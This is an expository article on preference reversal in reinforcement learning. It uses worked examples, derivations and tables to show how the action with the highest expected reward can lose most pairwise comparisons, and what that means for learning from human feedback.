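# When the action with the highest expected reward loses most human comparisons: preference reversal in multi-step decisions

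## Returns, action values and pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, the learner that makes the decisions, can act well over a series of steps when chance affects what follows and each step can bring a numerical reward. The usual standard for a good action is the total reward that it brings on average. Another way to judge two actions is to take one outcome of each, ask a person which outcome is better, and repeat with fresh outcomes. By that standard the better action is the one whose outcomes win more often. The two standards can pick different actions. Preference reversal is the case in which the action with the highest average reward loses more than half of its comparisons against some other action. (Psychologists use the same name for a different finding, about people who choose one gamble and yet put a higher price on the other.)

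### A tree with one choice and one chance node

Suppose a courier at a depot can deliver a parcel by one of two routes. The main road always gets it there late, which earns 5. The mountain pass is open three days out of four, and then the parcel arrives early and earns 8. On the other days snow closes the pass, and a courier who took it earns nothing. The courier learns whether the pass is open only after setting out. As a tree, the depot is a choice node with two branches. The road branch ends at 5, and the pass branch leads to a chance node with two outcomes, 8 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25.

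This tree is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of multi-step decisions that involve chance. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define the version with a fixed number of steps by a set of states, a set of actions, the number of steps H, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The courier's states are the depot, the road, the open pass and the closed pass, and H is 2 because the choice of route comes at the first step and the fee at the second. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) shows that any Markov decision process unrolls into a single-player game tree, in which the player's choices alternate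 with moves by chance.

A trajectory is one run of states and actions from a start state to the end, for example "depot, take the pass, pass open, deliver". Its return is the total reward collected along the way, which is 8 in this example. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in every state at every step, and it may choose at random. Because of chance, one policy can produce many trajectories with different returns.

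The action value is the expected return of taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. For the pass it is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6, and for the road it is 5. The pass is therefore the reward-optimal action at the depot, meaning the action with the highest action value when all later choices are optimal. The value of 6 is an average over many trips, and a person who watches a single trip over the pass sees a return of either 8 or 0.

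Many treatments also discount later rewards by a factor below one, which keeps the sum finite when a process has no last step. Chen and colleagues use a fixed number of steps, so the sum is finite without a discount, and they leave it out.

### Backward induction

The courier has no decision to make after leaving the depot, so the two action values come directly from the tree. In most problems, an action's value also depends on later decisions. Suppose the main road passes a farm where the courier may stop for a second parcel, worth another 4. The road's value now depends on the courier's policy at the farm. If the policy is to drive on, the road is worth 5 and the pass, worth 6, is still the better choice. If the policy is to stop, the road is worth 9 and becomes the better choice.

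Backward induction removes the ambiguity by solving the last step first. At the farm, 9 is more than 5, so an optimal courier stops, and the road state has the value 9. That number then stands in for everything that can happen after the turn onto the road, and the choice at the depot becomes a comparison of 9 with 6. In general, write Vₕ(s) for the best expected return still obtainable from state s at step h, and set it to zero once the last step is over. Then, for h = H, H − 1 and so on down to 1, the calculation repeats two lines:

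Qₕ(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′)

Vₕ(s) = the largest Qₕ(s, a) over all actions a

Here rₕ(s, a) is the reward at step h, Pₕ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, the sum runs over all possible next states, and Qₕ(s, a) is the action value under optimal later choices. These are the Bellman optimality equations. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, they require computing only 200 action values instead of comparing all 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) deterministic policies.

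The method works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a single number per state, its expected return, is all the information about the future needed to choose an earlier action. The method also shows that "the reward-optimal action" is well defined, apart from ties. Chen and colleagues note that at least one deterministic policy has the highest value in every state at every step.

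### Outcome comparisons and win rates

All of this takes the rewards as given, but for many tasks nobody can write them down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to watch two clips of an agent's behaviour in a video game or a simulated robot task, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. The researchers split the preference evenly when a judge marked the clips as equally good, and dropped the pair when a judge marked them as impossible to compare. The researchers found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than score them.

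An outcome comparison is a judgement of which of two sampled trajectories is better. The simplest assumption is that the judge always prefers the trajectory with the higher return. In that case, Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates the preferences. Real judges also make mistakes, but this idealised judge is the right one to begin with, because any disagreement between average reward and comparisons then cannot come from errors in judgement.

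We compare two actions in the same state by independently sampling one trajectory that starts with each and follows the same policy afterwards. The win rate of action a against action b is the probability that the trajectory from a has the higher return, plus half the probability that the two returns are equal. Counting ties as half makes the two win rates of a pair add up to one and gives an action a win rate of one half against itself. For example, two independent trips over the pass tie with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and the first has the higher return with probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the win rate is 0.1875 + 0.625/2 = 0.5.

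The next example removes the farm and gives the courier a ferry as a third route. The ferry earns 6 in calm weather, which has probability 0.8, and 3 in rough weather.

| Route | Possible returns | Action value | Win rate against road | Win rate against ferry | Win rate against pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 5 always | 5 | – | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Ferry | 6 (0.8) or 3 (0.2) | 5.4 | 0.80 | – | 0.25 |
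| Mountain pass | 8 (0.75) or 0 (0.25) | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |

The pass has a win rate above one half against each of the other routes, which makes it the majority-preferred action, called a Condorcet winner in the literature on voting and on learning from comparisons. For this courier, it is also the reward-optimal action. A majority-preferred action may not exist, because three or more options can beat one another in a cycle. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, therefore use the von Neumann winner for general preferences, which extends the Condorcet winner and always exists.

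### Learning from human feedback

Developers train dialogue systems such as ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's comparisons to train a policy. In the common form, they first fit a reward model, a function that gives each trajectory or response a score, to the comparisons. They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that the higher-scored item wins. They then train the policy to maximise the expected score. Other methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

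The second route can fail if the two standards disagree. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, propose a method of this kind that, like backward induction, starts at the last step. It compares the actions there until one has clearly beaten all the others, fixes that action, and moves back one step. The method aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, but it can only select actions that win most of their comparisons against each alternative. As the paper states, it therefore finds the optimal policy only if that policy is the Condorcet winner.

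### Why the two standards can part

Both standards start from the same list of possible pairs of outcomes. For the pass against the ferry there are four:

| Pass earns | Ferry earns | Probability | Difference | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.60 | +2 | Pass |
| 8 | 3 | 0.15 | +5 | Pass |
| 0 | 6 | 0.20 | −6 | Ferry |
| 0 | 3 | 0.05 | −3 | Ferry |

The gap between the action values, or expected returns, is the sum of each difference multiplied by its probability: 1.2 + 0.75 − 1.2 − 0.15 = 0.6, which matches 6 − 5.4. The win rate is the total probability of the pairs that the pass wins, 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. It ignores the size of the differences, so a win by 5 counts no more than a win by 2.

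If every action leads to one fixed outcome, the action with the higher return has the higher action value and wins every comparison, so the two standards cannot disagree. A predictable environment is not enough to ensure this, because a policy that chooses randomly at later steps also spreads an action's returns over several values. A language model that samples its words at random is such a policy.

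Random returns can make action values and win rates disagree, but they don't always. If, for every threshold, action a is at least as likely as action b to earn more than that threshold, then a's action value is at least as high as b's, and its win rate against b is at least one half. The action with the higher average return also can't lose more than half of its comparisons when the difference between the two returns is symmetric around its average, because deviations in one direction are then as likely as deviations of the same size in the other.

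The same guarantee does not hold when the chances are lopsided. If the fee for an early delivery rises from 8 to 80, the action value of the pass rises from 6 to 60, but its win rate against the road stays at 0.75. The judge in each comparison already preferred the early delivery and cannot express that it is now ten times as good. So an action can get most of its value from a rare branch, a low-probability continuation whose return differs greatly from the usual one, but that branch affects the comparisons only as often as it occurs. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with only two steps and two actions in which the reward-optimal action loses most of its comparisons for this reason.

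## A two-step example in which the best action loses most comparisons

In the example that Zhang and colleagues construct, the agent begins in a start state with two actions. Action 1 leads with probability 1/D to a state that gives a reward of D, and otherwise to a state that gives 1 − ε. Action 2 always leads to a state that gives 1. Each of these three states offers only one action, so the agent has no choice at the second step. D is greater than 2 and ε is strictly between 0 and 1, so action 1 usually gives somewhat less than action 2 and occasionally gives far more.

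The action value of action 1 is

(1/D) · D + (1 − 1/D) · (1 − ε) = 1 + (1 − 1/D)(1 − ε)

Action 2 has value 1. The rare branch of action 1 alone contributes D × 1/D = 1, and the common branch adds to that. Action 1 is therefore reward-optimal for every permitted D and ε.

Action 2 always returns 1. Action 1 returns more than 1 in the rare branch and less than 1 in the common branch, so it wins a comparison with probability 1/D, which is below one half because D is greater than 2. Action 2 therefore wins most comparisons, even though its expected return is lower.

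The running example sets D = 10, as Zhang and colleagues do in their simulations. The table uses ε = 0.1 as the main setting and ε = 0.9 as a variant.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of action 1 in the rare branch (probability 0.1) | 10 | 10 |
| Return of action 1 in the common branch (probability 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Action value of action 1 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Action value of action 2 | 1 | 1 |
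| Win rate of action 1 against action 2 | 10% | 10% |

In the main setting, action 1 loses nine comparisons in ten by a margin of 0.1 and wins the tenth by a margin of 9, so its average margin is 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81. In the variant, it loses by 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the average margin falls to 0.09, a ninth of its former size, while the win rate stays the same. An agent that follows the comparisons picks action 2 in both settings. Its average return per run is therefore 0.81 lower than it could have been in the main setting (about 45%) and 0.09 lower in the variant (about 8%).

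Collecting more comparisons does not help, because action 1's true win rate is 10%. The chance that it wins more than half of 20 comparisons is less than one in a million. With single-outcome comparisons, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues would therefore settle on action 2. Its estimate of the win rate would be accurate, but the win rate is the wrong quantity to estimate if the aim is a high expected return.

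### An earlier version with small rewards

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same structure, but compares two policies instead of two actions. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The other earns 0.01 every time. The first has an expected return of 0.1, ten times that of the second, but a judge who never errs prefers it in only 10% of comparisons. Reversal requires a winning margin (0.99 here) that is large relative to the losing margin (0.01), but the rewards themselves can be small, since no return in this example exceeds 1.

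Xu and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantees, which assume that whenever one policy has a higher value than another, its win rate exceeds one half by at least a fixed positive constant times the difference in value. In their example the better policy leads by 0.09 in value but its win rate is 0.4 below one half, so the assumption fails for every positive constant. They prove that the assumption holds if transitions are deterministic and the judge favours the higher return with the same probability, above one half, in every comparison. When transitions are random, the assumption rules out some processes, and without it three policies can beat one another in a cycle.

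### Derivation: when a sure alternative wins most comparisons

Both examples set a risky option against a sure one, and a short derivation gives the general condition for reversal in that situation. Let the sure alternative return v. Let the risky action return v + g with probability p and v − l otherwise, where the gain g and the loss l are both positive. The risky action wins exactly when the better outcome occurs, so its win rate is p. Its expected advantage over the alternative is

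Δ = p · g − (1 − p) · l

This is positive when p · g is greater than (1 − p) · l. Dividing both sides by p · l gives

g / l > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is the odds against the better outcome. For a reversal in which the risky action is the better one, the chance p must be below one half, so that the risky action loses most comparisons, and the ratio of gain to loss must be greater than these odds, so that the action is still better on average.

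In Zhang and colleagues' process, p = 1/D, g = D − 1 and l = ε, so the odds against the rare branch are D − 1. The first condition becomes D > 2. The second becomes (D − 1)/ε > D − 1, which holds exactly when ε < 1. These are the two restrictions that Zhang and colleagues place on their parameters, so neither could be loosened without losing the reversal. With D = 10, the gain must be more than 9 times the loss. It is 90 times the loss when ε = 0.1 and 10 times the loss in the variant with ε = 0.9, which only just meets the condition. In Xu and colleagues' example, the ratio is 99, also with odds of 9.

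The required ratio depends heavily on p. It is 99 when the better outcome has a chance of 1%, but only 3 at 25% and 1.5 at 40%. The better outcome therefore need not be rare. An action that gains 2 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6 has an expected advantage of 0.2 but loses 60% of its comparisons. The courier's mountain pass from the previous section becomes a case of reversal if it is open one day in four instead of three days in four, and an early delivery earns 80. The gain over the road is then 75 and the loss is 5, a ratio of 15 when only 3 is required. The pass is worth 20 on average and the road 5, but the pass loses three comparisons in four.

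If the risky action has more than two possible outcomes and never returns exactly v, the same inequality applies, with g as the average gain over the outcomes above v and l as the average loss over those below it. More simply, without ties, the risky action loses most comparisons exactly when its median return is below v, and is better on average exactly when its mean return is above v, so reversal occurs when v is above the median and below the mean. In the main setting of the running example, action 1 has a median return of 0.9 and a mean of 1.81, so it would lose most comparisons to any sure alternative worth between 0.9 and 1.81, despite being better on average.

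It is well known in statistics that the mean and the median can rank two distributions differently. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) gives one pair of distributions in which the expected values match the intuitive ranking and the medians reverse it, and another pair in which the opposite happens. When one action has a certain return, the action with the higher median wins most comparisons. When both returns are uncertain, the action with the higher median can lose most comparisons. Suppose one action returns 2 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise, and the other returns 1 with probability 0.55 and 3 otherwise. The first has the higher median, 2 against 1, but wins only when it returns 2 and the other returns 1, which happens about 30% of the time.

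### Derivation: how low the win rate can go

A better action can lose most comparisons, but there is a limit to how badly it can do if returns have a ceiling. Suppose no return exceeds R, the sure alternative returns v, and the risky action has an expected return of v + Δ, where Δ is positive. Outcomes below v can only pull the average down, so the outcomes above v must contribute at least Δ to the expected difference. Each of them lies at most R − v above the alternative. Writing X for the return of the risky action,

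Δ ≤ (R − v) · P(X > v)

The win rate is at least P(X > v), since ties can only add to it. Hence

win rate ≥ Δ / (R − v)

The same argument works for two uncertain actions if the largest possible difference between their returns takes the place of R − v.

In Zhang and colleagues' process, the highest return is D, and the lower limit on action 1's win rate is (1 − ε)/D. Its actual win rate is 1/D. With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 9% and action 1 wins 10% of comparisons, which is close to the lowest win rate possible for an advantage of 0.81 and a highest return of 10. At ε = 0.9, the limit is 1%, far below the actual 10%, because most of the rare branch's contribution offsets losses in the common branch.

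Reversal is therefore impossible when Δ is at least half of R − v, because the better action then wins at least half of its comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 10, with a sure alternative worth 5, an action that is better by 2.5 on average cannot lose most comparisons, and one that is better by 1 must win at least 20% of them. A designer who knows the range of possible returns can use this to limit how much expected return could be lost by choosing the action that wins most comparisons.

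Without a ceiling there is no such limit. In the original process, a larger D lowers the win rate towards zero but the advantage never reaches 1, because the reward in the rare branch grows only as fast as its probability falls. Suppose instead that the rare branch pays D² and still occurs with probability 1/D. Its contribution to the action value is now D² × 1/D = D, which grows without bound. With ε = 0.1:

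| D | Win rate of action 1 | Action value if the rare branch pays D | Action value if the rare branch pays D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.81 | 10.81 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.89 | 100.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.90 | 1,000.90 |

In the last row, action 1 is worth about a thousand times as much as action 2 but loses 999 of every thousand comparisons. As with the courier's early delivery, the size of the rare reward affects the action value but not the win rate, so a larger reward can make up for a lower probability only in the action value. *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) separates the same two aspects for random quantities in general. One is the probability that the first quantity does not exceed the second, which is the basis of an ordering called stochastic precedence. The other is the difference between them at each possible outcome. The paper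 proposes two new orderings that use both, on the ground that using either alone leads to worse choices in some situations.

### A rare disaster

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, draft of November 2026) gives the mirror case. The first action always returns 0. The second returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for a mean of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The first action now has the higher expected reward, but it loses 90% of its comparisons. (Yu reports 0.8, the second action's share of wins minus its share of losses.) A learner that moves towards whichever action wins more comparisons ends up choosing the second, and gets −20 in one run out of ten.

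The condition from the first derivation applies here with the roles exchanged. The sure action has the higher mean when the ratio of the loss to the gain exceeds the odds in favour of the gain. Here the ratio is 20 and the odds are 9 to 1. If the bad outcome were −8 instead of −20, the second action would have a mean of 0.1 and would be the right choice. A judge would make the same choices in both cases, because −8 and −20 are both worse than 0. The lower limit also applies, with the worst possible return in place of the best. The sure action leads by 1.1 on average and wins by at most 20, so it must win at least 5.5% of comparisons, and it wins 10%.

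In a sample of ten outcomes of the second action, there is about a 35% chance that the −20 never appears, which makes the action look strictly better than the alternative. The problem is therefore easy to mistake for a lack of data. A larger sample would correct it if we were averaging returns, but when we count comparisons, each −20 is only one loss, and nine one-point wins outweigh it.

Yu also ran a similar simulation with five options and a single step, in which one option won 90% of comparisons but had a lower mean reward than another. Training on comparisons ended on the option with the highest mean in none of 20 runs, whereas training on the unnormalised numerical rewards did so in all 20. This failure appeared where frequent small wins came with rare large losses, but in two further tasks with Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise, training on comparisons found the best option every time.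 Yu warns that comparisons alone will give too little weight to rare large losses where those matter.

The two kinds of reversal have different consequences. When the rare branch is a success, an agent that follows comparisons settles for a modest, safe return and misses the chance of a large one. When the rare branch is a disaster, the agent takes a risk that the sure action would have avoided. The arithmetic is the same, and reversing the sign of every return in the running example turns the first kind into the second. The second kind will usually be more serious because it produces occasional catastrophes, and the win rate does not reflect their severity.

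### What the judge sees

These examples assume that the judge sees one realised outcome of each action and ranks the two by their returns without error. The first assumption causes the problem. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes two orderings that come from the same reward function, one that ranks single trajectories by return and one that ranks probability distributions over trajectories by expected return. The judge compares single outcomes by return, but choosing the best action requires comparing expected returns.

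The judge's ordering does not determine which action has the higher expected reward. If the reward in the rare branch of the running example drops from 10 to 1.5 and ε stays at 0.1, the judge still ranks the rare branch above action 2 and action 2 above the common branch, so every comparison comes out as before. But the value of action 1 is now 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.96, so action 2 is better. The two actions have equal value when the rare branch's reward is 1.9. No number of comparisons from this judge can show whether that reward is above or below 1.9, so no method that has only these comparisons can reliably find the reward-optimal action. In a related result about training on comparisons, Yu proves that if the judge makes no errors, applying any strictly increasing function to the returns it compares does not change the training signal.

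The second assumption, that the judge makes no mistakes, matters more when the rewards being compared are close. A judge who could not tell 0.9 from 1 would split those comparisons evenly, and action 1 would win 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 55% of the time, which removes the reversal. At ε = 0.9, the judge would have to confuse 0.1 with 1, which is much less likely. The ε = 0.9 variant has the smaller advantage but is more robust, since it does not rely on the judge noticing a tiny difference.

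Zhang and colleagues' example needs two steps because their judge evaluates each trajectory by its expected reward, even if the reward itself is random. If action 1 led to a single state that gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0.9 otherwise, the judge would compare 1.81 with 1 and choose action 1 every time. The reversal appears only because action 1 leads by chance to one of two states, and the judge sees which one occurred. Yu's example has only one step, and its judge compares the rewards actually drawn. Whether a judge takes the odds into account depends on what the judge is shown and asked to assess. A judge who weighed the odds of both branches, or who compared average returns over large enough batches of outcomes, would prefer action 1 in the two-step example as well.

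## Longer chains of decisions and cycles among plans

In the two-step example, the reward-optimal action loses most comparisons because its good branch is rare. In a longer process, a reversal can also build up from steps that each win a large majority of comparisons.

Suppose an agent holds a stake of 1 and may continue or stop at each step. If it continues, the stake grows by half with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent loses all of it and the process ends. If it stops, its return is its current stake. At any stake, one more step multiplies the expected return by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the reward-optimal policy is to continue for as long as the process allows. One more step also wins 80% of comparisons against stopping.

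### Five plans in a cycle

With four steps available, the agent has five plans. Under plan k, the agent continues k times and then stops, unless it loses the stake first. The plan returns 1.5ᵏ with probability 0.8ᵏ and nothing otherwise, so its expected return is 1.2ᵏ. The last five columns give the win rate of each plan against the others when the two runs are independent.

| Plan | Return if the stake survives | Chance of survival | Expected return | Against 0 | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
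|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | – | 20.0% | 36.0% | 48.8% | 59.0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 80% | 1.2 | 80.0% | – | 32.4% | 43.9% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 64% | 1.44 | 64.0% | 67.6% | – | 40.0% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 3.38 | 51.2% | 1.73 | 51.2% | 56.1% | 60.0% | – | 44.6% |
| 4 | 5.06 | 41.0% | 2.07 | 41.0% | 46.9% | 51.6% | 55.4% | – |

Plan 4 beats plan 3 whenever plan 4's stake survives, which has probability 0.4096. The plans tie when both end with nothing, which has probability 0.5904 × 0.488 = 0.288. A tie counts as half a win, so plan 4's win rate against plan 3 is 0.4096 + 0.144 = 0.554.

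Each of plans 1 to 4 beats the plan before it, but plan 0 beats plan 4, so no plan wins a majority against every other plan. Plan 4 has the highest expected return, but it loses to both plan 0 (stopping at once) and plan 1 (stopping after one step).

Safer steps delay this reversal without preventing it. If the stake survives each step with probability p, it survives m steps with probability pᵐ. Once pᵐ falls below one half, a plan of m steps loses most comparisons with stopping immediately. This happens at four steps when p = 0.8 and at 69 steps when p = 0.99. The longer plan still has the higher expected return if the growth at each step more than makes up for the risk.

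### Backward induction with comparisons

Suppose backward induction keeps the action that wins most comparisons in each state, instead of the one with the highest value. In each state, a judge compares the outcome of stopping with the outcome of continuing and then following the actions already chosen for the later steps. The size of the stake doesn't affect the comparison, because both outcomes scale with it.

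| Steps left | What happens after the choice to continue | Win rate of continuing | Choice by comparisons | Choice by expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step in all | 80.0% | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | 2 steps in all | 64.0% | Continue | Continue |
| 3 | 3 steps in all | 51.2% | Continue | Continue |
| 4 | 4 steps in all | 41.0% | Stop | Continue |
| 5 | 1 step, then stop | 80.0% | Continue | Continue |
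| 6 | 2 steps, then stop | 64.0% | Continue | Continue |
| 7 | 3 steps, then stop | 51.2% | Continue | Continue |
| 8 | 4 steps, then stop | 41.0% | Stop | Continue |

The pattern repeats every four steps. With five steps left, the agent would stop after one more step, so continuing runs the risk only once and wins the comparison easily. With eight left, continuing would again mean running the risk four times.

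An agent that follows this policy therefore stops at once if it starts with 20 steps, for a return of 1. Continuing to the end would give it a 1.2% chance of about 3,325 and a 98.8% chance of nothing, an expected return of about 38. If the agent starts with 19 steps, it continues three times and stops, for an expected return of 1.73. The odds and rewards are the same at every step, so they don't explain the difference between 19 and 20.

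The policy also does badly on the majority comparisons used to choose it. With four steps left it stops, but stopping loses 80% of its comparisons with plan 1, which continues once and then stops. Plan 1 is not an option at that point because backward induction has already selected continuing with three steps left. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) describes two kinds of agent. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them, as in the table. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan at the start and keeps to it, even if it would choose differently on reaching a later state. An agent that maximises expected utility is both sophisticated and resolute, because the rest of its best plan is still the best plan at every later point. With majority comparisons, the two kinds of agent can act differently.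 A resolute agent could carry out plan 1, though it would still have to choose among five plans that each lose to at least one of the others.

### Why majorities do not add up along a path

The cause is easiest to see if all plans face the same random outcomes, so that a step that destroys the stake does so under every plan that reaches it. Each extra step then has a definite effect on each run.

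| Comparison | Gain in expected return | Longer plan wins | Longer plan loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 with plan 0 | 0.200 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Plan 2 with plan 1 | 0.240 | 64.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Plan 3 with plan 2 | 0.288 | 51.2% | 12.8% | 36.0% |
| Plan 4 with plan 3 | 0.346 | 41.0% | 10.2% | 48.8% |
| Plan 4 with plan 0 | 1.074 | 41.0% | 59.0% | 0% |

The gains in expected return add up to the total in the last row. The wins don't add up, because a stake that survives the fourth step has also survived the first three. An agent can lose its stake only once, so each step's losses fall on different runs. Each step loses in only a minority of runs, but together they lose in a majority (20% + 16% + 12.8% + 10.2% = 59%).

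If three plans return x, y and z, then x − z = (x − y) + (y − z), and the equation still holds when each return is replaced by its average. A comparison records only the sign of each difference, and signs do not add in this way. Backward induction on comparisons therefore needs more than a single number per state, because the value of a future depends on the alternative it is compared with.

Cycles can occur without a risk of ruin or even a difference in expected return. Take three actions, each with three equally likely returns: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. All three have a mean of 5. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of the 9 possible pairings of returns. Changing the 9 to 90 raises the first action's mean to 32 but doesn't change any of the comparisons, so the first action still loses to the third. Any cycle among options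 whose means are not all equal contains a preference reversal, because if no option beat one with a higher mean, all the means in the cycle would have to be equal.

In a sequence of choices, a cycle can also make the result depend on the order of the options. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues use a set of dice popularized by Martin Gardner in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*. Die A has one face with 1 and five with 4, die B has five faces with 3 and one with 6, and die C has three faces with 2 and three with 5. Each die has a mean of 3.5. A beats B with probability 25/36, B beats C with probability 21/36, and C beats A with probability 21/36. In the sequential version, the player first decides whether to throw A, and chooses between B and C only after declining A.

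Backward induction by comparisons picks B at the second choice, then compares A with B and picks A. If the first choice is whether to throw B, the same method picks C from the remaining pair and then picks B over C. If the first choice is whether to throw C, it ends with C. The method always selects the die offered at the first choice, even though the player can reach the same three dice in all three trees.

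### When comparisons give the right answer

Xu and colleagues prove that such cycles can arise in a two-step decision process even if the judge makes no errors. Their process starts with a choice among three actions. The first leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.01 otherwise, the second always leads to 0.02, and the third leads to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. The second beats the first in 80% of comparisons, the third beats the second in 60%, and the first beats the third in 52%. The expected returns are 0.208, 0.02 and 0.3, so the third action has the highest expected return but narrowly loses to the first.

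The same paper proposes a learning method, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), that works backwards as described above. In each state it runs a dueling bandit algorithm, which finds a winning option through repeated pairwise comparisons. The guarantee for PPS relies on the earlier assumption that a better policy's win rate exceeds one half by at least a constant C times its lead in value, whichever state the comparison starts from.

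The proof uses the assumption to convert a bound on win rates into a bound on value. With H steps and a tolerated total shortfall of ε, the bandit algorithm finds an action in each state whose win rate against every alternative is at most Cε/H below one half. Under the assumption, that action's shortfall in value is at most ε/H. These shortfalls add along a path, so the total over H steps is at most ε. The conversion fails on the stake-growing chain. With four steps left, stopping wins 59% of its comparisons with continuing but is worth 1.07 less, so PPS would learn the repeating pattern in the table however many comparisons it made.

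When the assumption and a further transitivity condition hold, the number of comparisons needed with a suitable bandit algorithm grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the square of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. PPS needs a simulator that can start from any state. A second method, PEPS, avoids this requirement by giving the agent an artificial reward for reaching the state where it needs a comparison. In simulations on a 4 × 4 grid and on random processes with 20 states and five steps, PEPS did better than two earlier methods. None of these simulations used a process built to violate the assumption.

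The assumption holds when transitions are deterministic and the judge has a constant error rate below one half. Each deterministic policy then produces a single trajectory, so comparing two policies means comparing two fixed numbers, and such comparisons cannot form a cycle. The argument does not extend to policies that choose at random, but PPS avoids this problem in a deterministic process because it compares only deterministic continuations.

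### A ranking without cycles can still fail

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) shows that ruling out cycles does not guarantee an optimal policy. The paper replaces the reward function with a ranking of probability distributions over trajectories, and calls a policy optimal if no other policy does better from any history that can occur. Such a policy may not exist even when the ranking is complete (it orders every pair) and transitive (it has no cycles).

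The counterexample has two actions, red and blue, and each action is followed by an observation that is heads or tails with equal probability. The ranking places distributions with fewer reds on average higher, unless every trajectory in the distribution begins with blue followed by heads, in which case more reds are better. At the start, no policy can make heads certain, so the best policy avoids red throughout, including after blue and heads. Once blue and heads have occurred, the exception applies and red becomes the better action, so no policy can be best at both points.

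Consistency removes the problem. A ranking is consistent if, whenever distribution B is at least as good as A, mixing each with the same third distribution C in the same proportions leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has a deterministic optimal policy. They also prove that a policy is optimal if, at every history that can occur, it does at least as well as taking any single action there and then following the policy. Backward induction works under these conditions because improving one branch can never make the whole plan worse.

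Consistency is a weaker condition than the existence of a reward function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking matches expected reward for some reward function if and only if it is complete and transitive and meets two further conditions. The first is a stronger form of consistency, in which the implication also runs from the mixtures back to A and B. The second, interpolation, requires that a distribution ranked between two others be exactly as good as some mixture of them. A ranking that compares one average and uses a second only to break ties violates interpolation, so no reward function expresses it, but it still has an optimal policy.

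Majority comparison is neither transitive nor consistent. In the stake-growing chain extended to eight steps, continuing after seven successes beats stopping by 80% to 20%. But when the plans are compared from the start with independent runs, plan 7, which stops after seven successes, beats plan 8, which continues. Plan 7 wins 17.5% of comparisons and loses 16.8%, and the rest are ties. Mixing both options with the same large chance of earlier ruin is enough to reverse the majority, though only by a small margin.

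### Choosing a policy by its probability of winning

Some researchers take the probability of winning as the goal itself. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, calls this criterion probabilistic dominance. One policy is at least as good as another if its trajectory is at least as likely to be the better of the two as the worse, which means a win rate of at least one half. Weng lists three responses to cycles: assuming conditions that exclude them, replacing the pairwise majority with a stronger voting rule, or allowing a random choice among policies, which guarantees that an optimum exists.

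Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, apply a broader family of criteria to processes with a fixed number of steps. A function φ(x, y) measures how strongly the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). To compare two policies, the agent averages φ over independent draws of one outcome from each. If φ is the difference between the two returns, the criterion is expected return. If φ is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the criterion is probabilistic dominance.

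Ordinary backward induction is valid again when the opponent is fixed. Each final outcome then has a score, its probability of beating the opponent minus its probability of losing, which the agent can treat as a reward. In the five-plan chain, the best reply to each of plans 0 to 3 is the next plan, and the best reply to plan 4 is plan 0. An agent that kept switching to the best reply to its latest policy would cycle through the five plans indefinitely.

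In the 2016 work with Zanuttini, the agent instead responds to the record of all its past outcomes, which leads to a randomised solution. One test was a simulated car race in which driving faster raises the risk of leaving the track and being eliminated. It compared this learner with three ordinary reward learners. Each of the three lost one point per unit of time if it completed the course, and they lost 10, 25 and 40 points respectively if eliminated. In the last column, a tie counts as half a win.

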